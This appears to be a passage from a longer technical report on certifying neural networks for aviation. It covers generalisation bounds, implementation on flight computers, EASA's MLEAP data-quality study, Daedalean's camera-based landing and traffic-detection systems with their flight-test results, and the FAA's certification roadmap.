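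Researchers have since found better bounds for large networks. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) starts from the same failure, that bounds covering the whole range of possible weights are vacuous for networks with far more weights than they need to fit the data. It reviews bounds that consider the worst case only over a set of weights that depends on the data.

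Earlier non-vacuous bounds often required developers to compress or otherwise modify the network. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, obtain bounds for trained networks without modifying them. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses a surrogate, a second model for which a good bound is available. The network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. The extra data used to measure disagreement is cheaper because it needs no labels.

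Some of the new work avoids counting weights. *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds that depend on the size of the weights and the geometry of the training and test data, not on the VC dimension. An applicant using these bounds would have to know how images encountered in operation relate geometrically to the training images. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) bases its bounds on the quality of the network's internal representation of the data.

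For language models, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) keeps the weights fixed and bounds the generalization gap that comes from choosing a prompt, the text that instructs the model. There are far fewer possible prompts than settings of the weights, but still so many that the bounds can be loose. For a 20-word prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the counting argument used above for compression gives a bound of 0.33 with 1,000 examples. The paper tightens such bounds by using prior information about which prompts are likely to work.

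A generalization bound can be non-vacuous and still be too weak for aviation. For a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, guaranteeing an error rate below 60% is a real theoretical achievement, since guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, but such a guarantee would be useless for a runway detector. An applicant also has to test the final model. With 10⁵ independent test images, a bound computed from training data would have to come within about 0.4 percentage points of the true error rate to be as informative as the test.

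None of these newer bounds appears to have been submitted to an aviation authority as certification evidence. In an August 2026 discussion of EASA's requirements, Christensen and colleagues still considered the theoretical bounds too loose for large networks. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), early attempts to certify neural networks in aerospace concentrated on formal verification, the kind of proof that Reluplex produced for small collision-avoidance networks.

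### From the training computer to the aircraft

All these guarantees concern a mathematical function, but an aircraft carries a program running on a chip. Developers usually train networks on graphics processors (GPUs), using large software packages such as TensorFlow, which by April 2021 had more than 9,500 source files in C++ alone. In flight, the network needs a computer that always produces its output in time and comes with certification evidence. Cima and colleagues found that the ordinary processors with such evidence were too slow for computer-vision networks. GPUs were fast enough, but their makers kept much of the design secret. Chips that developers configure or design themselves offered more control but took more work to verify.

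Moving the network from one computer to the other can change its outputs. Two software packages may treat the edges of an image differently or interpret the same setting differently. Rounding can also change the outputs, because computers round after each operation and the new computer may perform the operations in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1.

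Developers also change the network deliberately through quantisation, which replaces 32-bit numbers with, for example, 8-bit integers that many small computers process faster. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the 256 available values are about 0.008 apart, so a weight of 0.5 becomes roughly 0.502 and a weight of 0.003 becomes zero. In one common method, developers also run sample data through the trained network to set the range of its internal signals. This sample needs to be representative, as the training data does. If it contains no snow, a bright snow scene could produce signals outside the range, which the computer would replace with the nearest limit.

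Pruning removes parts of the network that contribute little. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed about 30% of the operations from two image networks. The error on a standard benchmark fell from 6.75% to 6.60% for one and from 6.96% to 6.94% for the other. Developers usually train a network further after pruning it, which produces a different function. The pruned network may therefore fail on different images even when its average error hardly changes.

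### Checking the deployed network

A guarantee for the trained network f̂ carries over to the converted network T f̂ if the two are similar enough. Cima and colleagues list possible conditions, from the strongest to the weakest:

| Condition | In symbols | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Same output for every input | (T f̂)(x) = f̂(x) for all x | Every property of the function |
| Similar output for every input | m(f̂(x), (T f̂)(x)) < ε for all x | Limits on the error, widened by ε |
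| Same output for nearly all inputs met in operation | P((T f̂)(x) = f̂(x)) > 1 − ε′ | Limits on the average error rate, widened by ε′ |

Here x is an input, m is a distance between outputs, and ε and ε′ are tolerances for the conversion, separate from the tolerance for the generalisation gap. If the trained network misplaces the runway by less than 5 metres on average, and conversion never moves its answer by more than 0.5 metres, the converted network's average error is below 5.5 metres. The last condition works like the surrogate argument. If a detector is wrong on less than 3% of inputs, and the converted version disagrees with it on less than 0.2%, the converted version is wrong on less than 3.2%.

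Such conditions can be hard to prove after quantisation or pruning, so Cima and colleagues propose that the applicant run the converted network on the aircraft's own computer, measure its error there and derive the guarantee from that result. This works because the VC bound does not depend on where the weights came from, and a test-set bound requires only a fixed model. A complexity-based bound must use the family of converted networks as its model family.

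Extensive tests of the finished network might also reduce what the applicant has to prove about the training software. Under DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool (show that it is trustworthy) if it could introduce an error into airborne software and nobody verifies its output. Cima and colleagues doubted that training software could meet the requirements for such a tool, but tests of the network check the training software's output.

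The bound determines how practical the direct method is. A flight computer that processes six images a second would need less than five hours for 100,000 test images, but about 650 years for the 124 billion training images in the VC example.

Comparing the two versions is still useful when the error is measured on board, because it is a more sensitive way to detect conversion faults. Suppose conversion changes the answer for one image in a thousand. The error rate moves by at most 0.1 percentage points, well within the 0.43-point margin for 100,000 test images. But engineers who compare the two versions image by image should find about a hundred disagreements, and can look for the cause. Cima and colleagues recommend the comparison mainly for traceability. They also advise developers to quantise and prune during the original training, so that later steps change the network as little as possible.

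*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) also addresses how to make the onboard program compute the function that the trained model describes. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) deals with this step for a model that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight.

In its concept paper, EASA separates the evidence for the trained model from the evidence for its implementation. If an applicant moves an approved model to a new flight computer, EASA expects the generalisation bounds to stay the same and lets the applicant reuse the earlier evidence for them, but the implementation objectives apply again. If the applicant changes the training environment, the objectives for both the model and its implementation apply again, including the request for bounds.

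## The MLEAP study of data and generalisation methods

Nearly all the bounds discussed so far require data that follow the distribution met in operation. EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find workable means of compliance for both the bounds and the data. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the EU's Horizon Europe programme. Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus, carried it out with LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory, and Numalis, which makes software for analysing neural networks.

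The consortium's results appear in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's final report. The opinions in it are the consortium's and do not bind EASA. According to EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023), the consortium reviewed more than 80 sources and 60 assessment methods for data alone. It chose 20 methods and tested them on small public data sets, then tried the more promising ones on aviation applications.

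Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, the report's executive summary, describe three such applications and their targets. EASA (2024) presented the results at the project's closing event in July:

| Application | Task | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control speech | Transcribe spoken instructions despite noise and accents | Word error rate of 10% | Airbus's model did very well on Airbus's recordings and poorly on others |
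| Visual inspection | Find dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy | 61.91% for dents, 41% for lightning strikes |
| ACAS Xu | Reproduce the tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones | 100% agreement | Good, but below 100% |

Two of the three applications fell short at least partly because of their data. Airbus's speech recordings came from a few French airports, and a test set drawn from the same recordings would not have exposed this weakness. For lightning strikes, the consortium had 28 training images and three test images. Even if a detector got all three right, the 95% lower confidence bound on its accuracy would be only 37%.

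### From operating conditions to data requirements

EASA's data objectives start from the ODD. Under DA-03, the applicant defines the ODD parameters of the ML constituent and traces them, where applicable, to parameters of the operational domain (OD), which describes the conditions for the whole system. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that the ODD has to be more detailed than the OD because developers use it to select and check data. (They also warn that road-vehicle engineers use "ODD" for the system-level description, which EASA calls the OD.)

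For a runway detector, the OD might include landing in visibility of 1,500 metres or more. The ODD would then contain the corresponding parameters that affect the image, such as the contrast between runway and grass. If the manufacturer later wants to allow landings in 800 metres of visibility, it can use the trace between the OD and the ODD to identify which image parameters change and which new data to collect. Some ODD parameters, such as blur from a vibrating camera mount, may have no counterpart in the OD.

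Under DA-04, the applicant should then write down data quality requirements. These might include a minimum number of images in each visibility band, or a limit on how far a labelled runway corner may be from the real one. Under DM-07, the applicant should verify the data against these requirements throughout data management. The associated DM-07-1 and DM-07-2 cover completeness and representativeness.

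To check completeness, an applicant needs a list of the conditions in the ODD. To check representativeness, the applicant also needs to know how often each condition occurs in service, and for a new kind of system there may be no record of that. The consortium considered this one of the main difficulties in the field.

### Counting samples in cells

The most direct check of completeness is to divide each ODD parameter into bands, treat every combination of bands as a cell, and count the samples in each cell. Ten parameters with five bands each give 5¹⁰ cells, or about 9.8 million. A set of 10,000 images can cover at most about 0.1% of them. Putting 30 images in every cell would take about 293 million images, and an eleventh parameter with five bands would multiply that by five.

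The applicant can strike out impossible cells, such as heavy snow at 35 °C, but far more remain than anyone can fill. One alternative is to count the images in each combination of only two parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 counts in total, and with 10,000 evenly spread images each count would be 400. However, this method can miss gaps that involve three conditions at once, such as a wet runway at night with a crosswind.

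The consortium tested a more flexible method that searches for the most general combinations that have too few samples. It tried the method on a popular practice data set of 891 *Titanic* passengers, which includes 577 men and 342 survivors but only 109 men who survived. If the analyst requires 223 samples (a quarter of the passengers), "men" and "survivors" each have enough but "men who survived" does not, so the method reports that combination. If the analyst requires only 100, the combination has enough samples and is not reported. EASA described the method as inherently useful for completeness, though the consortium ran it mostly on toy data sets.

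Continuous parameters must first be divided into bands, and the choice of bands can determine the outcome. In a separate review of the ACAS Xu data, the consortium grouped samples by the distance between the two aircraft. It labelled distances above 2,000 feet "safe", and 94.87% of the samples fell in that band, while none fell between 1,001 and 2,000 feet. The reviewers attributed this uneven distribution to their arbitrary choice of bands rather than to the data. They concluded that experts in the application should set the bands beforehand.

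### Plots and entropy

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many parameters with a few new ones, each a weighted sum of the originals, chosen to preserve as much of the variation as possible. Analysts plot the first two new parameters and look for holes and clumps. The consortium expected an even cloud from the ACAS Xu tables, which are supposed to be complete, but the plot showed vertical lines with clear gaps between them.

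The probable explanation is that each parameter takes only a few values in the tables, such as 12 for each aircraft's speed and 10 for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The first component also accounted for nearly all of the variation. This may be due to the units, since distances in feet run into the thousands while angles in radians stay between −π and π, and the consortium noted that it still had to check the scaling. The plot showed holes in supposedly complete data, but a flat plot can also hide real holes, just as a hollow ball casts the same shadow as a solid one.

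Entropy measures how evenly samples are spread over categories:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples in category i. For five equally common categories, H is log₂ 5, or about 2.32, which is the maximum. If one category holds 96% of the samples and the other four 1% each, H drops to 0.32. This detects imbalance, but real flying is itself unbalanced, so a representative data set may well have low entropy. A high value is at best a hint of completeness.

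The consortium also calculated the entropy of individual images from their pixels. It compared photographs of crops and weeds that two teams had taken for a farm-robot competition, one with an ordinary camera and the other with a multispectral camera that produced false colours. The two sets had similar patterns of entropy, and the consortium concluded that one could be considered representative of the other, though it advised confirming this with other metrics. This conclusion is generous, because entropy calculated from pixel values ignores where the pixels are. Shuffling all the pixels in a photograph of a runway would produce noise with exactly the same entropy.

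### Goodness-of-fit tests

Representativeness looks like a standard statistical problem, namely whether a sample could have come from a given distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test answers this for one continuous parameter. It takes the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves:

D = max | F_data(x) − F_operation(x) |

Here F_data(x) is the share of samples with a value of x or less, and F_operation(x) is the share expected in service. For n independent samples, the test rejects a match at the 5% level if D exceeds roughly 1.36/√n. Suppose that half of the images, but only 40% of real approaches, have visibility below three kilometres. D is then at least 0.10. With 100 images the limit is 0.136, so the test may well miss the difference. With 1,000 images the limit is 0.043 and the test detects it. With 100,000 images the test would also reject a match because of a harmless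 difference of half a percentage point.

This kind of test was not among the nine groups of experiments that EASA listed for MLEAP, but the consortium's speech data show how it would behave. Women spoke 25% of the samples, while the consortium's reference figure for women among pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians was 4.9%. Splitting the samples by role showed that the mismatch was among controllers, where women spoke 49.5% of the samples against a reference of 20%. Women spoke 5.6% of the pilot samples against a reference of about 5%, which the consortium accepted as in line. A formal test would have rejected even the pilot samples, because with 41,152 samples the difference between 5.6% and 5% is almost six standard errors. The test would also have wrongly treated the samples as independent, since one pilot can contribute many of them. Statistical significance doesn't show whether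 the difference matters for transcribing speech, so someone still has to decide that.

Testing parameters one at a time also fails to check their combinations. Suppose half of all approaches take place at night, half in rain, and a quarter in both. A data set with half its approaches at night and half in rain passes both tests even if it contains no approaches on rainy nights.

### Why these checks say little about images

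Cell counts and goodness-of-fit tests use only the parameters that describe an image, such as distance, visibility and sun angle. Two photographs can match on all three although one shows fresh runway markings and the other shows worn ones. If wear is not an ODD parameter, a data set with no worn runways can pass every test. Working on the pixels does not solve this, because even a small image has far too many pixel values to divide into cells, and the distribution of brightness gives little information about which objects are in the picture.

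Sample similarity is meant to compare the content of data sets. A trained network turns each sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that is supposed to place similar samples close together, and the analyst compares two data sets by comparing their embeddings. The consortium tried this on speech, first comparing three recordings with exact copies of themselves. The score should have been 1.0, but three runs gave 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66, apparently because the network produced a different embedding each time it processed the same file. The consortium tried four kinds of speech embedding in all and found that none captured meaning, so it never applied the method to the air traffic control recordings. The method may still work with better embeddings, but it can only detect differences that the embedding network has learned to represent.

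The consortium had somewhat more success with tools that look for specific defects. Cleanlab, an open-source package, flagged 284 of the 3,659 training images of dents as blurry and 143 as near-duplicates. A person still has to check the flagged images, but there are far fewer of them than in the full training set.

Galibert and colleagues concluded that all the methods remain "fuzzy" and require rigorous expert analysis, and that none is sufficient alone. They recommend combining checks before training, based on the ODD, with checks after training, based on where the model performs poorly. They also note that completeness and representativeness conflict, because developers have to over-represent rare cases for a model to learn them.

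### Estimating generalisation

For the bounds objectives, the consortium implemented published generalisation bounds (EASA's slides list 13 in one place and 17 in another). These included complexity-based bounds, PAC-Bayes bounds, and bounds based on stability, meaning how much the trained model changes when one training example is changed. The consortium calculated the bounds before and after training, first for networks that classify small images of clothing and then for the aviation applications.

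Before training, the bounds were vacuous for networks with many more weights than they needed. After training, they were tighter but still too loose to be useful for deep networks. Some bounds were tight for small networks with a lot of data. ACAS Xu fits that description best of the three aviation applications, because it has 45 fairly small networks and very large tables. It is also the only one where engineers can check every table entry, so they need a bound least there.

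The consortium had also hoped that bounds would help developers choose between network designs. Galibert and colleagues warn against using them this way, because some measures based on the size of the weights are negatively correlated with generalisation. A developer who picked the design with the smallest bound could end up with the network that generalises worse.

The consortium recommended measuring performance on the test set, comparing it with performance in training, and studying how the errors are distributed, since a remaining 5% of errors may be harmless or may all occur in one dangerous situation. It did not recommend any single bound as a means of compliance, but kept bounds as supplementary evidence, along with simulation, statistical hypothesis tests and conformal prediction. In conformal prediction, the model gives a set of possible answers, and developers use held-out data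 to make the set large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. This guarantee is also an average and assumes that future data resemble the held-out data.

These recommendations leave many decisions to experts, who choose the bands and thresholds, find a reference population, and judge how much mismatch is tolerable and whether the errors are acceptable for the system. The consortium proposed, as a reasonable first step, that designers document whether they have ensured completeness and representativeness, which method they used and why, and that experts then judge whether this is sufficient. An authority would therefore have to assess the designer's argument without an agreed pass mark.

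### What reached later EASA texts

EASA states that it used preliminary results from MLEAP's interim report of May 2023 to enrich the draft of Issue 02 of its guidance. The final version of Issue 02 came out two months before MLEAP's final report.

At the closing event, EASA acknowledged that the methods tested on toy data did not provide satisfactory generalisation bounds and called generalisation "a key enabler" for AI at higher criticality levels. It planned to add the chapters on data and generalisation to its means of compliance through Issue 03 of the concept paper, the industry standard ARP6983 and rulemaking task RMT.0742. Proposed Issue 03 followed in June 2026, later than planned. Christensen and colleagues describe it as having separate objectives for *a priori* and *a posteriori* bounds. EASA had singled out the same distinction in MLEAP's proposed development process, so the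 project probably influenced how the objectives were structured.

MLEAP appears to have had less influence on the choice of methods. In November 2025, a year and a half after its final report, Werner and colleagues wrote that there was still no regulatory guidance on which tools and methods applicants should use to meet EASA's objectives.

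## Daedalean's landing and traffic-detection systems

Daedalean, EASA's partner in the two CoDANN projects, applied learning assurance to two camera-based products that it intended to sell. One guides a light aircraft towards a runway, and the other detects nearby aircraft in flight. The landing system has the fuller public record because EASA uses it as an example in its guidance and the FAA sponsored a year-long study of it. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) is the report of that study. The FAA put it online in May 2022 (AVweb, 2022).

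The study examined whether the system could help pilots of light aircraft land and serve as a backup when GPS fails or someone interferes with it. It also examined whether the W-shaped process meets the intent of the FAA's certification and development assurance processes. Daedalean wrote the report, so the company was assessing its own product. According to a notice at the front, the conclusions do not necessarily represent the FAA's views and are not FAA policy.

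### From camera image to landing guidance

The landing system's only external sensor is a forward-facing camera that takes six 12.3-megapixel pictures a second. The system handles each picture in five steps:

1. A neural network called the runway detector draws a box around each runway it finds. Conventional tracking software links the boxes from one picture to the next.
2. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software cuts out the area around it and resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels.
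3. A second network, the runway extractor, estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the small picture, such as the angle between its left and right edges.
4. A formula converts these numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. It also needs the runway's real width, which comes from a database, because a single camera cannot distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one further away.
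5. A Kalman filter smooths the result. This standard algorithm combines each new estimate with a prediction based on how the aircraft has been moving, and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

The display then shows how far the aircraft is from the chosen descent path and draws the estimated runway outline over the camera image. If the outline matches the runway in the image and the runway width in the database is correct, the calculated position is also correct, so a pilot can check the network's output by eye.

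The runway extractor consists of four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Each has about 2.25 million weights and produces an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The system averages the four estimates and treats large differences among them as a sign that the image is unlike the training data.

The traffic-detection system resembles the first step of the landing system, but its network finds aircraft instead of runways, and a conventional tracker then follows them. Cima and colleagues chose it as their example because of its possible safety benefit, complexity and potential use in more autonomous aircraft. Balduzzi and colleagues considered the runway detector so similar to the traffic detector that they concentrated on the runway extractor, and most of the published measurements concern that extractor.

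### Intended use and criticality

The landing system works in daylight, on hard-surface runways, in visibility of at least four kilometres and with the sun more than 5° above the horizon. It gives guidance from two nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) to 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres) before the runway. In these conditions the pilot can normally see the runway as well.

The severity of a failure depends largely on whether a pilot can see the error. When the system only advises a pilot, Balduzzi and colleagues classify wrong guidance without a warning as major, because the pilot should notice the error by looking out of the window. The guidance function then needs assurance level C. When the system steers an aircraft with no pilot, the same error could cause the aircraft to fly into the ground, so the failure is catastrophic and the guidance function needs level A. Runway detection is at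 level D in both cases, because an aircraft that finds no runway can land another way.

EASA includes only the advisory version in its concept paper and classifies it as Level 1A, the lowest level of AI, in which the system helps a person take in and analyse information. EASA used its examples to check that the objectives were practical, and did not intend them to meet every objective.

### Training data and the missing test set

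Daedalean collected and labelled more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States. A trained person needed about 20 seconds to label each one. The company added more than 30,000 computer-generated images, then rotated, cropped and recoloured the training images to produce about 100 million samples. The altered copies make a network less sensitive to lighting and camera angle, but they contain no new runways.

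The real images also include many taken during the same landing. In Florida, for example, three two-hour flights produced about 20,000 images from just over 40 approaches.

To check completeness, Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 cells and found images in about 700 of them. Most of the empty cells represented approaches too dangerous to fly for practice. The data also included no runways wider than 50 metres, no desert surroundings, and too little bad weather. The researchers concluded that the data were not complete enough, and they left the check of representativeness to a future production-level analysis.

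They also did not prepare a labelled test set, because of the cost and because the system was still being designed. They used validation data instead, so the study went through the steps of learning assurance without the independent measurement that a test-set bound requires.

### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar runways

The validation data were nevertheless informative, because Daedalean had divided them into sets of about 2,000 images that differed from the training data to different degrees. One set contained random images from the training flights, some taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. Three contained whole approaches that the developers had left out of training, at Buochs in Switzerland, Brno in the Czech Republic and an airfield in Florida. Another contained runways that the network had never seen. These were the errors in the angle between the runway's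 edges:

| Validation images | Median error | 95th percentile | Errors within the network's stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from training flights | 0.4° | 1.8° | 78% |
| Excluded approaches, Florida | 0.4° | 1.1° | 75% |
| Excluded approaches, Buochs | 0.5° | 2.0° | 77% |
| Excluded approaches, Brno | 0.9° | 1.9° | 42% |
| Excluded runways | 1.7° | 6.6° | 22% |

The network had processed 27 million samples when the developers took these measurements, and the version that later flew may have performed differently.

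An aircraft two nautical miles out on a 3° descent is about 200 metres above the ground. If the runway is 30 metres wide and straight ahead, its edges form an angle of about 8.6° in the picture. If the network underestimates this angle by 0.4°, the formula overestimates the aircraft's height by about 10 metres. If the network underestimates it by 1.7°, the height is about 50 metres too high, and a pilot following the guidance would descend too low.

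The last column may be more worrying. If the errors were normally distributed and the network's uncertainty estimates were correct, about 68% of the errors would fall within one stated standard deviation. The network somewhat overstated its uncertainty in most of the sets from familiar runways, but only 42% of the errors fell within that range at Brno, and only 22% on unseen runways. The network was therefore most overconfident where it was least accurate. This affects the rest of the system because the Kalman filter uses the stated uncertainty to weight each estimate.

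Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network generalised well to new images of runways it had seen in training, but had memorised some features of those runways. They recommended more data from other runways, a simpler model or stronger alterations to the training images. A team that tested only on randomly selected images would have found a median error of 0.4° and missed the problem.

### A guarantee based on a hypothetical test set

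For their statistical guarantee, Balduzzi and colleagues used a test-set bound. They considered bounds based on the complexity of the model or data too weak to give tight guarantees, though useful for detecting overfitting, and ran out of time to calculate any. They divided each error by the network's stated uncertainty and assumed that the resulting ratios follow a normal distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average ratio in operation then differs from the average in the test by no more than

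√2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

Here σ is the spread of the ratios, n is the number of independent test images, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function, which is used in calculations with the normal distribution. With σ no greater than 5, a million images and δ of about 8 × 10⁻⁹, the margin is 0.029, so the average error in operation, measured in units of the network's own uncertainty, would be within 0.029 of the average in the test.

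Balduzzi and colleagues had not collected the million images. They assumed, "optimistically" in their words, that a test set of that size would give the same averages and spreads as their validation data. With 10,000 images, the margin would be 0.29, ten times as wide.

They also left out one runway whose errors were clearly biased, because it would have distorted their later analysis of the filter. They thought the bias was most likely caused by too little training data. Leaving out this runway undermines the guarantee more than the shortage of images does, since a bound that applies in operation requires a sample of the runways met in operation, including those where the network does badly.

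The assumption of a normal distribution is also weakest for the dangerous errors, because the ratios followed the normal curve well in the middle of the range and departed from it mainly at the extremes, where those errors are. Even a valid bound on the average ratio would not limit how often the guidance is off by 50 metres.

A real test set of this size seems feasible. Balduzzi and colleagues estimated that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that 20 people could label them in about six weeks. At 90 seconds per approach, the flying amounts to about 1,850 approaches. Spreading these over enough different runways would be harder.

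The study does not derive a failure probability per flight hour for either network or the complete system. Its probabilities are worked examples of how the tracker and filter could compensate for errors on individual images.

### What tracking and filtering contribute

The tracker drops a runway only after the detector has missed it in several consecutive pictures. Suppose the detector misses a visible runway in 10% of pictures. The chance of losing the runway at least once in five minutes, or 1,800 pictures, is about 1.6% if the tracker drops it after five misses in a row, and about 1.6 in ten million if it drops it after ten.

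This large improvement depends on each miss being independent of the last, but a single cause, such as glare from a low sun, can hide the runway in ten pictures in a row. The 10% is also assumed rather than measured. Waiting longer has a drawback too, because the system has to extrapolate the runway's position in the meantime.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the Kalman filter in simulations of two artificial approaches, one straight and one curved, adding random errors to the six runway numbers 20 times for each. The calculated positions were very noisy without the filter, particularly on the curved approach. The filter removed the large outliers.

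The simulated errors came from the distributions in the guarantee, so they did not include those from the biased runway. The simulation also drew a fresh error for every picture, whereas on real approaches the errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 pictures. Averaging 18 errors reduces the noise by a factor of about four if they are independent, but not if they are identical. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a complete analysis would have to account for this correlation.

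### The Florida flight tests

The flight tests provide the only measurements of the whole system. On 31 March 2021, a pilot from Avidyne, an avionics manufacturer, flew a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing and two FAA staff on board as observers. Over two flights, the aircraft made 18 approaches in Florida, some to runways at Vero Beach that were not in the network's training data.

Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. On the first approach, to a runway used in training, it began giving guidance 1.9 nautical miles out. For most of the descent it stayed within 0.3° of the path recorded by GPS. GPS was their most precise reference, and they assumed its position was uncertain by about 10 metres, so the test could not reveal small errors.

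Several things went wrong:

- During sharp turns the system lost the runway for a few seconds, because the onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds.
- On two approaches to Vero Beach it did not settle on the correct runway, because a parallel one had come into view first.
- Between airports it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.
- The database had a slightly wrong width for one runway, which made the distance and height estimates too low.
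- As the light faded, the system found the runway later and later, and on the final landing it did not find it at all.

A generalisation bound for the runway extractor would not have covered any of these failures. Some were due to the computer or the database. Others were due to the detector, and the bound applies only to pictures in which the detector has already found a runway.

The last failure prompted the FAA's only technical criticism in the report. FAA pilots remarked that they could see the runway in the evening when the system could not detect it. The final landing was well outside the system's stated light limits, but the remark is relevant because the product is meant to support a pilot's eyesight. The observers also had to judge whether the outlines and guidance looked right, but the report does not include their verdict on this or on the W-shaped process.

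The report is inconsistent about whether the system gave wrong guidance, the most serious kind of failure. According to the main text, the system detected a problem on the two Vero Beach approaches and gave no guidance. According to the appendix, which numbers the approaches differently, it tracked something outside the runway on two approaches and gave wrong guidance on at least one. These may be the same events. The software meant to reject unfamiliar pictures was switched off during the flights, and Balduzzi and colleagues write that the later version "easily classifies this situation". Their evidence comes from stored images of false detections, which the later version clearly separated from real runways. They offer no evidence from another flight.

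Eighteen approaches were too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if all of them had succeeded and been independent, the 95% lower confidence limit on the success rate would be only 85%.

### Applications for certification

Daedalean set out its certification plans in an undated roadmap. It applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design, to cover the traffic-detection system. In April 2022 the FAA responded with an issue paper and EASA with a certification review item. An issue paper serves much the same purpose as a review item, and neither is an approval. The company listed no application for the landing system, but it had target dates for both products:

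| Product | Assurance level | Planned certification |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic detection | C | 2023 |
| Landing guidance as an aid to the pilot | C | 2023 |
| Landing system in direct control of the aircraft in an emergency | B | 2024 |

Daedalean partnered with Avidyne and Honeywell to bring its products to market. Avionics News (2023) reported that Honeywell had also agreed to joint testing and had invested an undisclosed amount in the company. Daedalean's roadmap does not name a partner in the application itself.

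The plan for level B conflicted with EASA's March 2024 guidance, which ruled out learned components at that level for the time being, no matter how good the test data was.

In August 2025 the drone developer Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean, according to AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025). Destinus (2026) announced in January that it had completed the purchase for 180 million Swiss francs, about $225 million, and that Daedalean's work for civil aviation would continue. Destinus's chief executive, Mikhail Kokorich, also expected the acquisition to speed up the use of autonomous systems in interceptors, cruise missiles and drones, as quoted in ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026).

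As of late 2026, neither system is known to have been approved, although an approval could have been issued without much publicity. If none was, Daedalean's work shows that a company can carry out most of the steps of learning assurance on a real product and find serious weaknesses by doing so, but not whether an authority would accept the resulting evidence, even at level C. The lack of an approval would not mean that the FAA or EASA had rejected the statistics, since an application can also stall for technical or commercial reasons.

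## The FAA's approach and Collins Aerospace's cruise-level function

Daedalean sought certification for vision systems, which are among the hardest uses of machine learning to test. Collins Aerospace, a large American avionics manufacturer, started with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA had no general objectives like EASA's, but it agreed with Collins on how the company could show that the network meets the rules. The FAA prefers to decide what evidence is needed project by project and write general guidance later. It sets out this policy mainly in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024).

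### Existing rules and case-by-case evidence

The FAA's rules for aircraft systems are performance-based. They require a system to do its intended job without creating an unacceptable hazard, but do not prescribe how engineers build it. The FAA applied such rules when software first appeared on aircraft, and expects them to be adequate for trained networks too. But guidance on how trained networks can comply is missing. The FAA considers its guidance for software and complex hardware inadequate for them, because nobody can trace a network's weights to higher-level requirements.

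The FAA agrees on criteria with each applicant in an issue paper, whereas EASA has a list of objectives for every applicant. The FAA doubts that a single guideline prescribing one type of evidence would suit all applications. After several similar projects, it plans to turn the common criteria into certification position papers, and eventually into advisory circulars. It scheduled the first position papers for early 2026 but gave no date for the circulars.

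Pham (2023), the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning at the time, reported in *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA* that an advisory subcommittee had asked for more detail. The subcommittee wanted to know when guidance would appear for each level of criticality, for different sources of training and test data, and for updates to approved models. It called other regulators' roadmaps "vague, ambiguous, and not useful to the industry". The FAA's roadmap has a timetable but leaves most of these technical questions to individual projects.

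The FAA wants applicants to begin where mistakes do the least harm, such as on experimental aircraft or small drones, or in functions whose failure would have minor effects. In 2024 it estimated that authorities might agree on methods for highly critical systems in three to five years.

The roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. A manufacturer may collect data in service and retrain a learned model, but each new version must go through safety assurance. The FAA expects research on learning AI to take more than three years and suggests that such AI may require new rules, such as repeated certification. In practice this is close to EASA's position, since neither agency is ready to approve a model that retrains itself in flight.

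### What the roadmap asks about data and generalisation

The roadmap contains few specific demands about data. The developer must consider the full range of conditions the product will meet during its life. For instance, a system that monitors pilots' health must work for all pilots, not only those from ethnic groups common in the training data. The FAA also suggests stress testing the component extensively, then testing the system and the aircraft.

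The FAA's roadmap sets no minimum amount of test data or confidence level, and it does not require a generalisation bound. It mentions generalisation only among the topics that need more research. The FAA planned one study of black-box testing, in which engineers judge a system only by its outputs, and another of numerical methods for analysing a model during training and qualification. It also proposed that industry write a standard for black-box validation, covering learned systems for which such validation is enough. A test-set bound would fit this standard well, because it too depends only on a fixed model's outputs.

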